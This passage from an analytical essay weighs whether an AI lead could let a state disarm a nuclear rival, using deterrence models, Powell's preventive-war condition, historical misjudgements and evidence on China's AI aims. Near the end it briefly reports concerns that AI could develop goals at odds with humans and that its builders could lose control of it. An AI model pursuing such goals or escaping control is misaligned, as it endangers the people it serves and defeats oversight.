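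Large cost savings would still matter. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, though not Russia's. At a tenth of the price, it would cost about $17.5 billion a year, which the United States could easily afford. North Korea might then lose much of its ability to deter an American attack, long before Russia did.

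Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that is meant to cross an ocean on its own. Fearon adds that people smuggle huge quantities of drugs into the United States, and that a state that no longer trusted its missiles might smuggle in small nuclear devices and hide them near cities.

### How sure a leader could be

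Patell and Guest report that Coates doubts AI would bring a decisive advantage, because so many technical conditions would have to hold at once. If a leader has a 95 per cent chance of success against each of submarines, launchers, silos and command systems, and these chances are independent, it has only an 81 per cent chance of success against all four. With good missile defence, the leader could miss a few targets and still succeed, so Coates's conclusion depends heavily on missile defence staying poor.

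How much an 81 per cent chance is worth depends on the stakes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest gain that would justify a first strike:

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-p)D}{p},$$

where $p$ is the chance that the strike works, $D$ is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and $I$ is the cost of the attack itself. Suppose that failure would cost the leader twenty cities, and ignore $I$. With an 81 per cent chance of success, victory would have to be worth more than four cities to the leader. With a 99 per cent chance, it would have to be worth only a fifth of a city. A small improvement in confidence can therefore make a large difference to the temptation.

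The formula assumes that the leader is safe if it waits, but a government that expects to be attacked anyway will accept much worse odds. The paper uses the formula to contrast nuclear deterrence with a race to AGI, where the paper assumes that the loser could not retaliate at all. Using the paper to support premise 4 would therefore be circular.

No government could know $p$ with much confidence. Fearon stresses that a disarming strike is a single event with thousands of uncertain steps, and that it can't be fully rehearsed. A navy can test its sensors on its own submarines, but not on decoys its rival has kept secret. Malware is just as hard to test, since trying it on the rival's real command system might look like the start of an attack. AI could run better simulations, but people would have trouble telling whether these were more accurate or only more detailed. Nikita Lalwani, a former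 White House official who works on this subject with Winter-Levy, asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported, with complete certainty, where all of China's weapons were.

The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that some of the necessary calculations may be impossible for any computer, however advanced, because the information is missing. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Premise 4 can fail even if Geist is wrong, because a leader who can't verify a plan has good reason not to risk twenty cities on it.

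### Whether the rival would have time to respond

A leader would also have to build its new weapons before its rival adapted. Pimpale estimates that building them would take two to five years once the leader had a large enough lead in AI. His full scheme includes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. The American lead in AI over China has averaged seven months. Unless that lead became much longer, China would, well before the interceptors were ready, match the AI that the United States had when it started building them.

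Such a programme would also make it hard to surprise the rival. The strike is easiest when the target's launchers are in their garrisons, but a country that sees its rival launching thousands of interceptors is unlikely to keep its launchers there. Pimpale suggests disguising orbital weapons as data centres in space. That might hide a satellite's purpose, but a single spy could reveal it.

Defenders can also be slow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that changes to strategic weapons usually take a very long time, perhaps too long if AI greatly speeds up science. It also suggests that constant innovation could probably preserve some ability to retaliate, at the risk of an arms race. Whether defenders can adapt in time depends largely on which changes they need to make. A new class of submarine takes decades to develop, but a government can send more of its existing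 submarines to sea within weeks.

Fast progress would be most dangerous if it came entirely from software. Suppose a new AI system could suddenly locate Chinese launchers in satellite images the United States already had. Nobody would see any construction, so China might not know its launchers had become easier to find. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a takeoff over weeks or months could change their conclusion, though they expect armed forces to need longer to test and trust new systems.

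Fearon objects to answering every such difficulty by imagining a more powerful AI. If AI could do anything that physics allows, including controlling the minds of a country's leaders, nobody could plan against it. Nobody should want to race for it either, because no government, including their own, could be trusted with it. The strongest form of premise 4 is therefore a poor reason to try to build such AI first, though this doesn't prove that such AI is impossible.

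On present evidence, an AI lead of a year or two would probably not overcome the Russian or Chinese nuclear deterrent, because the leading country would need too much new hardware and its rival would have cheap countermeasures. Smaller arsenals are more vulnerable. The effect of a sudden software breakthrough is harder to predict, and no one outside a few governments knows how close their surveillance already is to locating a rival's nuclear weapons.

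### Ability, belief and fear

A state that leads in AI may be able to disarm its nuclear rival without knowing it, or may wrongly believe that it can. The rival may fear being disarmed in either case, and even when the leader neither has the ability nor thinks it does. Arguments about AI and deterrence often treat evidence of the ability, the leader's belief in it, or the rival's fear of it as evidence of the other two.

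A state gains little from an ability to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons if it doesn't trust that ability, as American relations with Russia after 2006 suggest. Wrongly believing that it has the ability could be catastrophic. Fearon thinks a planned attack outside a crisis is unlikely, because the gains are seldom worth the risk. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. A government that thinks it can destroy most of the enemy's weapons may then attack because waiting looks even worse.

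A state can fear for its nuclear deterrent without strong evidence that a rival could overcome it. Russian worries about American missile defence, and about the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, seem to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo, even though America's 44 interceptors could not stop a serious Russian attack. States that fear for their deterrent can build more warheads, rely more on launch on warning, or let junior commanders fire without orders. Winter-Levy notes that such steps protect their ability to retaliate but make accidents more likely. Some states might consider a preventive attack on the leading state's AI projects.

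Horowitz (2026) expects AI's effect on stability between nuclear powers to depend fundamentally on their second-strike capabilities. Confidence in those capabilities also matters, and AI could weaken it even if it can't locate submarines. Uncertainty may also restrain the state that leads in AI, as the Modern War Institute essay points out, because a government that can't tell real launchers from decoys has less reason to strike first.

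### Pressure below the nuclear threshold

A country leading in AI that can't disarm its rivals can still pressure them. Fearon compares conflict between countries without nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins. With nuclear weapons, conflict is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is much weaker. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, but the United States can't make Russia give up anything its government considers vital.

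Nuclear deterrence gives much less protection to interests that aren't vital. Few governments would risk nuclear war over a disputed reef, a trade rule or a hacked power company. A state with much better AI could win many such contests, and might then move on to an ally or a border region that seemed marginal. It could also keep each demand too small to justify a nuclear threat, although the rival might lose a great deal in total. The rival would then have to decide where to stop giving way, and the leading state could misjudge where that was.

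AI could also give the leader an advantage in conventional war. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it to retake territory in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. Fearon suggests that better targeting might help China to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that such AI will favour the defender once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground. But if only one side can disable the other's communications, the attacker might win before both sides have the technology.

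More than 180 countries have no nuclear weapons. Some have a nuclear-armed ally, but they would have to trust it to risk its own cities for them. Nuclear deterrence gives the rest no direct protection against a state with a large lead in AI. Such a state could come to dominate much of the world without being able to overcome Russia's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines.

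## Why states fear a coming shift in power

Neither Russia nor China can be certain that its nuclear deterrent would survive a large American lead in AI. A government could fear such a lead without believing all four premises. Even if it put the chance of being dominated at only 24 per cent, as in the earlier example, it might consider acting before the lead grew.

### Anarchy and the security dilemma

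States fear a coming shift in power partly because there is no authority above them. A citizen whose neighbour buys a gun can rely to some extent on the police, but a state whose neighbour arms itself can rely only on its own forces and its allies. The UN Security Council can authorise force against an aggressor, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto this. International law has rarely, if ever, kept a government from starting a war, according to *Striking First* (2003), an essay on governments that considered attacking first.

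When states have no protector, one that arms for its own safety makes others less safe. They arm in turn, which creates what is called the security dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that its severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. A fortress can't invade another state, so it causes little alarm, but a tank can defend a border or cross it. AI is more like the tank, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a model is being used to find software flaws to repair or to exploit.

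In Jervis's account, two states that both want only safety can become enemies by misreading each other, so better information might help. John Mearsheimer is more pessimistic. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he argued that no state can be sure of another's intentions, least of all its future ones, and that great powers therefore try to gain as much power over their rivals as they can. This theory is called offensive realism. Mearsheimer thought that even the strongest state could almost never dominate the world, because armies have trouble crossing oceans against resistance. He made an exception for a state that could devastate its rivals with nuclear weapons without fear of retaliation. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would be in much the same position, so an offensive realist would expect every great power to want that advantage and to fear a rival getting it.

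Offensive realism predicts more fear between states than there is. France has enough nuclear warheads to ruin the United States, yet hardly anyone in Washington worries about them. Distance cannot explain this, because missiles cross oceans in half an hour, though Mearsheimer can use it to explain why Britain tolerated the rise of the United States before 1914. Americans seem to judge French intentions and trust their own judgement.

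Neither theory is enough to explain war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, accepts that anarchy and the security dilemma can lead to arms races, but points out that war is costly for both sides. If two governments agree on who would probably win, they could settle on roughly the terms the war would produce and avoid the loss of lives and money. Fearon suggests two possible obstacles to such a bargain. The first is that each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reasons to mislead. The second is the commitment problem.

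### A promise that a stronger state could break

Suppose Arvenia is about to gain much better AI than Belmark. Arvenia could promise not to exploit its new strength, and both countries might prefer that promise to a war. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both would know that the promise would be worthless once Arvenia became dominant, so Belmark may attack while it still can.

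In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, so Belmark could have reason to attack even if it expected no invasion. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. An Iraq that controlled much of the Gulf's oil could have raised prices and made demands, though nobody thought it would go on to invade the United States. Belmark has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than give in to new demands, Arvenia would gain less from its strength and Belmark would have less reason to fight now.

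Powell (2006) showed mathematically in *War as a Commitment Problem* that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is large and rapid enough. A simplified form of his condition follows.

Two states divide something worth 1 every year. The declining state would win a war now with probability $p_1$, and a war next year or later with probability $p_2$. War permanently destroys a share $d$ of the value, and the winner keeps the rest. Each year counts $\delta$ times as much as the year before, where $\delta$ is less than 1. For the declining state, a war now is worth

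$$\frac{p_1(1-d)}{1-\delta}.$$

If it keeps the peace, the most that the rising state can give it this year is everything, worth 1. From next year the rising state will offer only enough to make war not worth starting, which is $p_2(1-d)$ a year. Peace is therefore worth at most

$$1+\frac{\delta p_2(1-d)}{1-\delta}.$$

The declining state fights if war is worth more than peace, which simplifies to

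$$(1-d)(p_1-\delta p_2) > 1-\delta.$$

The table shows three cases. In each, the declining state has an even chance of winning now ($p_1 = 0.5$) and $\delta$ is 0.9.

| Chance of winning later | Share that war destroys | Left side | Right side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.328 | 0.1 | War |
| 45% | 20% | 0.076 | 0.1 | Peace |
| 10% | 95% | 0.0205 | 0.1 | Peace |

With the large fall to 10 per cent, peace holds only if war would destroy more than about 76 per cent of the disputed value. If the same fall took five years, in equal steps, the rising state could prevent war with yearly concessions, but it would have to give up 98 per cent of the disputed value in the first year and 72 per cent in the fifth. A fall over three years would be too fast for any concession to prevent war.

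Suppose the large fall is possible but not certain, and Belmark's chances otherwise stay even. Under the same assumptions, Belmark should attack if it thinks the fall is more than about 21 per cent likely. The 24 per cent from the four premises is slightly above that threshold, but this is a coincidence, because the example's numbers don't describe any real dispute.

The 21 per cent also depends heavily on who sets the terms after the shift. The simplified form assumes, as Fearon does, that the rising state will. In Powell's own version of the example, the declining state makes all the offers and keeps everything saved by avoiding war. The right side is then $1-\delta+\delta d$, or 0.28. A certain fall to 10 per cent still leads to war, but an uncertain one does so only if it is more than about 83 per cent likely. A state that fears a rival's decisive strategic advantage presumably expects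 the rival to dictate terms, so the 21 per cent figure is more relevant to AI. But the simplified form has a serious defect, because it predicts war over even the smallest decline if both states care almost as much about the distant future as about today. In that case, Powell's version predicts war only if the fall exceeds 25 percentage points, when war destroys a fifth of the value. This fits much better with the many small declines in history that led to no war.

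A state may still spend heavily to remove a danger that is too unlikely to justify war. In the simplified example, if the large fall were only 10 per cent likely, Belmark would not attack, but it would be willing to pay more than a quarter of a year's total disputed value to remove the risk. It might spend that on weapons, spies or research. Powell adds that such spending can itself become a reason for war. When Eisenhower wrote in 1953 about a possible duty to attack the Soviet Union, he was worried that the cost of permanent readiness would drive the United States to war or dictatorship.

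### Germany and Russia in 1914

The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. His claim is sweeping, but the fear of decline was strong in Berlin in 1914.

In the summer of 1914 Russia approved a programme to add nearly half a million men to its peacetime army by 1917, which would make it about twice the size of Germany's. It was also using French loans to build railways towards its western border, so that its army could get there in about 18 days instead of a month. The German war plan allowed roughly six weeks to defeat France before most of the German army turned east, so the plan would fail if Russia could attack in force much earlier.

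Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, said that in the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win. On 18 July Jagow wrote to the German ambassador in London that in a few years Russia would crush Germany with its numbers, its Baltic fleet and its railways. He added that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not shrink from a fight if one came.

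Fearon uses this case to show why the states could not reach a bargain. German and Austrian leaders could fear a stronger Russia even without expecting it to invade, because it could support the Balkan Slavs more boldly, and that might break up the Austro-Hungarian Empire, Germany's main ally. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid being attacked, but a stronger Russia would have been drawn into a bolder policy, which Austria would have had to tolerate. Such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing.

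Historians disagree about how much fear of Russia mattered. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders wanted a war to make Germany a world power, in which case the Russian programme mainly affected the timing. The political scientist Dale Copeland thinks fear of Russia was the main cause, and that German leaders deliberately steered the crisis of July 1914 towards war. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads responsibility among several governments. Fearon, citing the political scientist Jack Levy, notes that German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. He concludes that fear of Russia made them much more willing to risk a war but did not cause the war by itself.

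Fearon's conclusion fits the timing best. Moltke called for war, "the sooner the better", in December 1912, but Germany did not fight then. The fear was there in both years, but only the 1914 crisis, set off by the murder of the Austrian heir, was one in which Germany could count on Austria to fight. German leaders also had little idea how much they would lose. About two million German soldiers died, and the monarchy collapsed. If the government had expected losses on that scale, fear of Russia would have been a much weaker argument for war.

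### The United States and China's first bomb

Fifty years later the United States considered attacking China, a poorer rival, to stop it from developing nuclear weapons, but did not do so. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told the head of the CIA that Cuba and the Chinese nuclear programme were the two issues foremost in President Kennedy's mind. The National Security Archive (2001) reports that Kennedy and his top advisers considered bombing the programme or sending covert paramilitary teams. His aides also discussed a preventive attack with senior officials from Taiwan. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his diary for 21 June 1963 about an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) notes that the State Department's official history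 left this passage out.

In July Kennedy told Averell Harriman, who was negotiating a nuclear test ban in Moscow, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. Scholars still argue over what Kennedy meant. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, think he wanted to explore joint action with the Soviet Union, by force if necessary. Lawrence Freedman thinks he had nothing specific in mind and was not really pressing for an attack.

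Meanwhile, Robert Johnson, a State Department policy planner, was studying how much a Chinese bomb would change. In a long study finished in October 1963, he accepted that a bomb would help China deter attacks on its own territory, but thought it need not restrict American responses to Chinese aggression elsewhere in Asia. Even long-range missiles would not remove what he called the "basic asymmetry" between the two countries. The United States would face border clashes and Chinese support for revolutions much as before. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) credits the study with keeping the peace and says that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, received it favourably.

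Johnson then wrote a second paper about attacking the Chinese plants. His superior, Walt Rostow, sent it to Bundy in April 1964. In his covering note, *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (Rostow, 1964), Rostow described the paper as the broad consensus of officials from several departments. Johnson doubted that American intelligence had found all the important plants, and thought an attack might delay China by only a few years. He concluded that the bomb was not dangerous enough to justify great political damage or high military risks.

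On 15 September 1964 President Johnson discussed China's nuclear programme with Rusk, Bundy, the defence secretary and the head of the CIA. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, they tentatively decided against an unprovoked American attack but agreed to explore joint action with the Soviet Union. Bundy's memorandum of the meeting, which appears in Burr's *The United States, China, and the Bomb*, adds that if war with China began for some other reason, the United States would look closely at bombing the nuclear plants. McCone (1964), in *Memorandum of Discussion at Luncheon*, recorded that Rusk had told colleagues over lunch earlier that day that a Chinese test was inevitable and that he knew of no political action he would take if he learned its date. The Soviet ambassador gave Bundy no encouragement later that month, and China tested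 its bomb on 16 October.

The American decision not to attack China's nuclear program fits Powell's condition, because American officials had come to expect only a small fall in their own power. The United States had more than 29,000 nuclear weapons in 1964, and China's first few could hardly change who would win a war. But other explanations also fit. Bombing China could have started a larger war in Asia while the United States was being drawn into Vietnam, and an attack that only delayed the bomb would have achieved little. The documents mention both the small benefit and the large risk, so it is hard to say which was the deciding reason.

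Presidents Kennedy and Johnson faced the same Chinese nuclear programme. Kennedy seems to have been much more alarmed by it, perhaps because Robert Johnson's study appeared only a month before Kennedy's death. Leaders act on their own estimate of what a rival's new weapon will do, and in this case the estimate fell without any change in the weapon.

China's arsenal eventually became more important than the study suggested. It can now threaten American cities even after a US first strike, but this took sixty years, which gave both countries time to adjust.

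### Attacking on suspicion

Powell's condition treats the shift in power as outside either state's control. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that most large and rapid shifts come from decisions to invest in weapons. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, its threat to attack deters the investment. But if a state might build the weapon in secret and reveal it only when it is too late to respond, its rival may attack without conclusive evidence.

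This can lead to wars against states that aren't arming. Debs and Monteiro find that such mistakes become more likely as preventive attacks become more effective. The threat of an effective attack deters more states from secretly arming, so a larger share of those that look suspicious are innocent. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. William Spaniel replied that missing information can't explain that war, since Saddam Hussein had taken credible steps to reopen negotiations just before the fighting began. Spaniel is right that the United States had a chance to learn more. But a government that has decided a regime will cheat on any agreement may not care about inspectors' current findings.

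China's bomb raises a different problem for the theory, because China went ahead even though the United States was watching with aircraft and satellites. China was probably not deterred because the United States didn't think stopping the bomb was worth a war, and so couldn't credibly threaten one. Transparency therefore deters a weapons programme only if a rival would fight to stop it.

More information can also make war more likely. Powell points out that Britain became readier to fight Germany in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims. *Hedging for Better Bets*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, limited containment by a declining state gives a hostile rising state less reason to pretend to be friendly, so cooperation becomes a reliable sign of good intentions. Preventive war in the model is rational only against a state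 whose goals are known to be incompatible. This helps only a state that has some means of containing its rival, as China does to some extent with its rare-earth exports.

### Why AI is harder to judge than an army

A rival's progress in AI is harder to observe than the Russian regiments and railways that German officers could track before 1914. Satellites can photograph a data centre and help analysts estimate its electricity use, but they can't show what the models inside can do. American intelligence had a milder form of this problem in 1964, when it could see the Chinese nuclear test site but misjudged how much bomb material China had.

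Even people who use a model can misjudge what it can do. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) describes models that could win gold medals in mathematics but could not reliably run a small vending-machine business, and argues that this unevenness, combined with industry hype, makes AI hard for occasional observers to assess. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, some commentators concluded that progress had stalled, even though the model's scores on several widely used tests were in line with the earlier trend. A foreign government that can't examine a company's private models knows even less about them. For example, it could not test what else the unreleased model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim could do.

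Progress in AI may also be much faster than Russia's rearmament, which took three years, new railways and hundreds of thousands of recruits. An intelligence explosion inside a private company might leave Arvenia only a few months to make concessions, and Belmark might not learn of the shift until it was nearly over. Slow military adoption would give them more time, but Belmark could not be sure that adoption would be slow.

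Private ownership also makes promises harder. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a government decides whether to invest and can be deterred from doing so. American AI companies invest mainly because they expect profits, and the same data centre may serve office workers, drug researchers and the armed forces. Threatening the US government may therefore have little effect on what the companies build, and heavy investment is weak evidence of military plans. Private ownership also changes Fearon's problem of private information, because a government may want to hide its strength before a war, while a company raising money has reasons to exaggerate. Foreign intelligence services therefore have to judge whether a company's claims about superintelligence are a warning, an attempt to attract investors or both.

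*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to a race for superintelligence and argues that the commitment problem especially creates a significant risk of war before any state develops it. (The post calls such a war pre-emptive, but an attack to stop a future shift in power is preventive.) The destruction that a war between nuclear powers would cause is a strong reason to doubt this. In the example, even when the declining state's chances were certain to collapse, the result was peace if war would destroy 95 per cent of everything.

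That reassurance is weaker for sabotage. A rival that thought it could disable a few data centres without starting a nuclear war would expect much smaller losses, so a lower chance of being dominated might be enough to make it act. It would still face the difficulty Robert Johnson saw in 1964. It might not know where all the important facilities were, and the other side could rebuild them after the attack.

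## How states have misjudged a rival's technology

A government that wanted to sabotage a rival's data centres would have to rely on its own estimate of what the models inside could do. Governments have often misjudged their rivals' technology. Twice in the twentieth century, the United States built weapons at enormous cost to keep up with a rival that turned out to be behind.

### The German bomb

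Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin in December 1938 that uranium atoms could be split. Germany had a strong chemical industry, some of the world's best physicists and the uranium mines of the Sudetenland, which it had taken from Czechoslovakia in October 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin in 1933, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He drafted a letter warning President Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein signed it on 2 August 1939.

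Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt contained little evidence of a German weapons programme. He wrote that Germany had stopped selling Czechoslovak uranium and that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German foreign ministry official, worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which gave the physicists $6,000. He approved a much larger effort in October 1941, after a British study found that a bomb was feasible. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed some 125,000 people at its peak.

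The German army started a uranium project in September 1939, but early in 1942 it decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of most of the research. That June the physicist Werner Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb was possible in principle but would take years. Speer funded a small reactor project instead. Over the whole war, Germany spent roughly a thousandth as much on nuclear work as the United States did.

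In August 1943 Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, two leading physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, warned that Germany might have enough material for a large number of bombs by the end of the year. By early 1944 British intelligence had correctly concluded that Germany had no large-scale project, but Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, would not rely on its assessment.

In November 1944 Alsos, an American mission of soldiers and scientists that followed the advancing armies, found the papers of the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. They settled the question of whether Germany was close to building an atomic bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, read in them that Germany still had no working reactor and no plant for separating uranium isotopes. The Americans had started their first reactor in December 1942. In April 1945 Alsos found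 the last German reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction, in a cave at Haigerloch.

The American work didn't slow down. Groves wanted to check the remaining German sites, but the project had also acquired other purposes. Officials had discussed a Japanese target as early as May 1943, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. Some officials also worried about how they would explain $2 billion to Congress if nothing came of it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos that December because the German threat had gone, and hardly anyone joined him. He later recalled Groves saying, in March 1944, that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. (There is only Rotblat's word for this, and he published it forty years afterwards.)

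It is hard to blame Szilard or Roosevelt for the original mistake, because they could not find out what Germany was doing and Hitler with an atomic bomb would have been a catastrophe. But fear of Germany was needed only to start the project. Once there were factories, a budget and another enemy, news that Germany was not close to a bomb made almost no difference.

The German physicists were just as wrong about the United States. In August 1945, Britain was holding ten of them at a country house and secretly recording their conversations. When they heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the bomb was atomic. Some of them had assumed that they led the world in nuclear research.

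### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union announced in August 1957 that it had tested an intercontinental missile. On 4 October the same type of rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. In the first American attempt to launch a satellite, in December, the rocket rose about a metre and exploded on live television.

The Soviet Union did lead in large rockets, but the rocket that launched Sputnik was a poor weapon. It took many hours to prepare for launch and needed enormous, expensive launch pads that bombers could easily find. The Soviet leadership built only a few and waited for a better missile. Americans could see the Soviet lead but not how little usable military power it had brought.

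In November 1957 a committee under H. Rowan Gaither gave President Eisenhower a secret report, which the *Washington Post* described a few weeks later. The committee thought that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. It recommended building 600 intercontinental missiles instead of the planned 80, and spending an extra $44 billion over five years, more than half of it on fallout shelters. Eisenhower adopted only some of these recommendations. He had photographs from U-2 spy planes that showed little sign of Soviet missile bases.

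American intelligence then produced a series of estimates of how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have in about the middle of 1961.

| Date of estimate | Soviet missiles expected around mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Perhaps 500, in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 |
| August 1960 | 50 (army and navy), 150 (CIA) or 200 (air force) |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
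| Actual number | About 4 |

The figure of 500 was more than a hundred times too high. It was an estimate of how many missiles Soviet industry could build if its leaders chose to, but politicians and journalists readily took it as a forecast of how many it would build. The U-2 had also photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so the absence of missiles in its pictures didn't prove that there were none. Satellite photographs began to arrive in August 1960. They covered far more ground and eventually showed how few missiles the Soviets had. In October 1961 the United States had dozens of intercontinental missiles, plus 96 missiles on submarines.

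Several people and institutions gained from high estimates of the Soviet missile force. The air force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimate in August 1960. The army and navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest, and even that was about twelve times too high. Senator Stuart Symington, a former air force secretary who wanted to be president, got still higher figures from an executive at Convair, the company that built the Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Nikita Khrushchev also encouraged the mistake, boasting that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages. Eisenhower couldn't publish the evidence against the gap without admitting to the U-2 flights.

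Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour, but the White House disowned the remark. The American build-up continued until the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines. McNamara admitted in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

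In October 1961 McNamara's deputy publicly described how far ahead the United States was, which showed Khrushchev that his bluff had failed. The next year Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba. He wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, and he had very few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. After he had to withdraw the missiles from Cuba, the Soviet Union built intercontinental missiles much faster.

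In the mid-1960s, the United States underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. McNamara said in April 1965 that nothing indicated that the Soviet Union was seeking a strategic nuclear force as large as the American one. The Soviet Union had fewer than 300 intercontinental missiles at the time. By 1970 it had about 1,300, compared with 1,054 American ones, and most of the official forecasts made in between were too low. Analysts may have overcorrected after the missile gap, when they had overestimated Soviet forces. McNamara also had a reason to prefer low estimates, because he was trying to stop the air force from buying more missiles.

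### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Anyone can download many of China's AI models and see that they are close behind American ones, but it is much harder to establish what Chinese leaders want from AI.

China's published plans for AI are mostly about using it. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are aiming for a general-purpose technology for industry, health care, research and public services, not AGI. Under the "AI Plus" programme, which the State Council set out in August 2025, AI agents and smart devices are to reach a vaguely defined "penetration rate" of 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* quotes an official summary in which Xi Jinping calls for "deep integration" of AI with industry. The Business Times' *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation*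 reports that nearly half of China's provinces and municipalities have binding plans for AI in education.

In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project to build AGI. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that the country's top leaders might not want it.

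Some Chinese companies are clearly pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that AGI was his company's goal. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, called AGI only a beginning and superintelligence the ultimate aim. *China's Embodied AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites an expert review of Chinese scientific papers which found that China is working towards AGI, as it says it is. But the usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, so a city government that promises to support it may only want better chatbots.

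Low Chinese spending is only weak evidence that China is not racing hard, because a company can't spend money on chips that nobody will sell it. Chan compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Alibaba's yearly average is less than 3 per cent of the $650 billion that the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend in 2026. But according to IT Brief New Zealand, a speaker in a debate on export controls quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that bans on advanced chips were the problem and money never had been.

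China does have a crash programme for chips, which Chan himself compares to the Manhattan Project. Chinese-made chips had 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had held 90 per cent or more. The programme alone doesn't show that China wants superintelligence, because a government that had lost its foreign chip supplier would need one even if it only wanted cheap AI in its factories.

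If China pooled its companies' chips for one giant project, or hid the results, that would be stronger evidence that it was racing for a monopoly. So far its leading laboratories mostly publish their models, which is odd in such a race but sensible for a follower that wants customers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. There are small exceptions, such as China telling its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, according to a Reuters report listed in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*.

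The evidence may also be going out of date. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes a November article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, which warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect and threaten human survival. One specialist called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, though the article didn't call for slowing down. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, which fits Zhipu better than Alibaba.

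*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is probably the most balanced assessment. It considers four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and concludes that the approach is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never do so.

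Stokes is equally cautious about what the winner would gain. A country with AGI would still have to apply it to particular tasks and do them more cheaply than by other means. He suggests five ways AGI could change the balance of power: faster growth, influence over information, new weapons, loss of control over the AI, and political upheaval that follows from the rest. The last two could easily hurt the country that built it.

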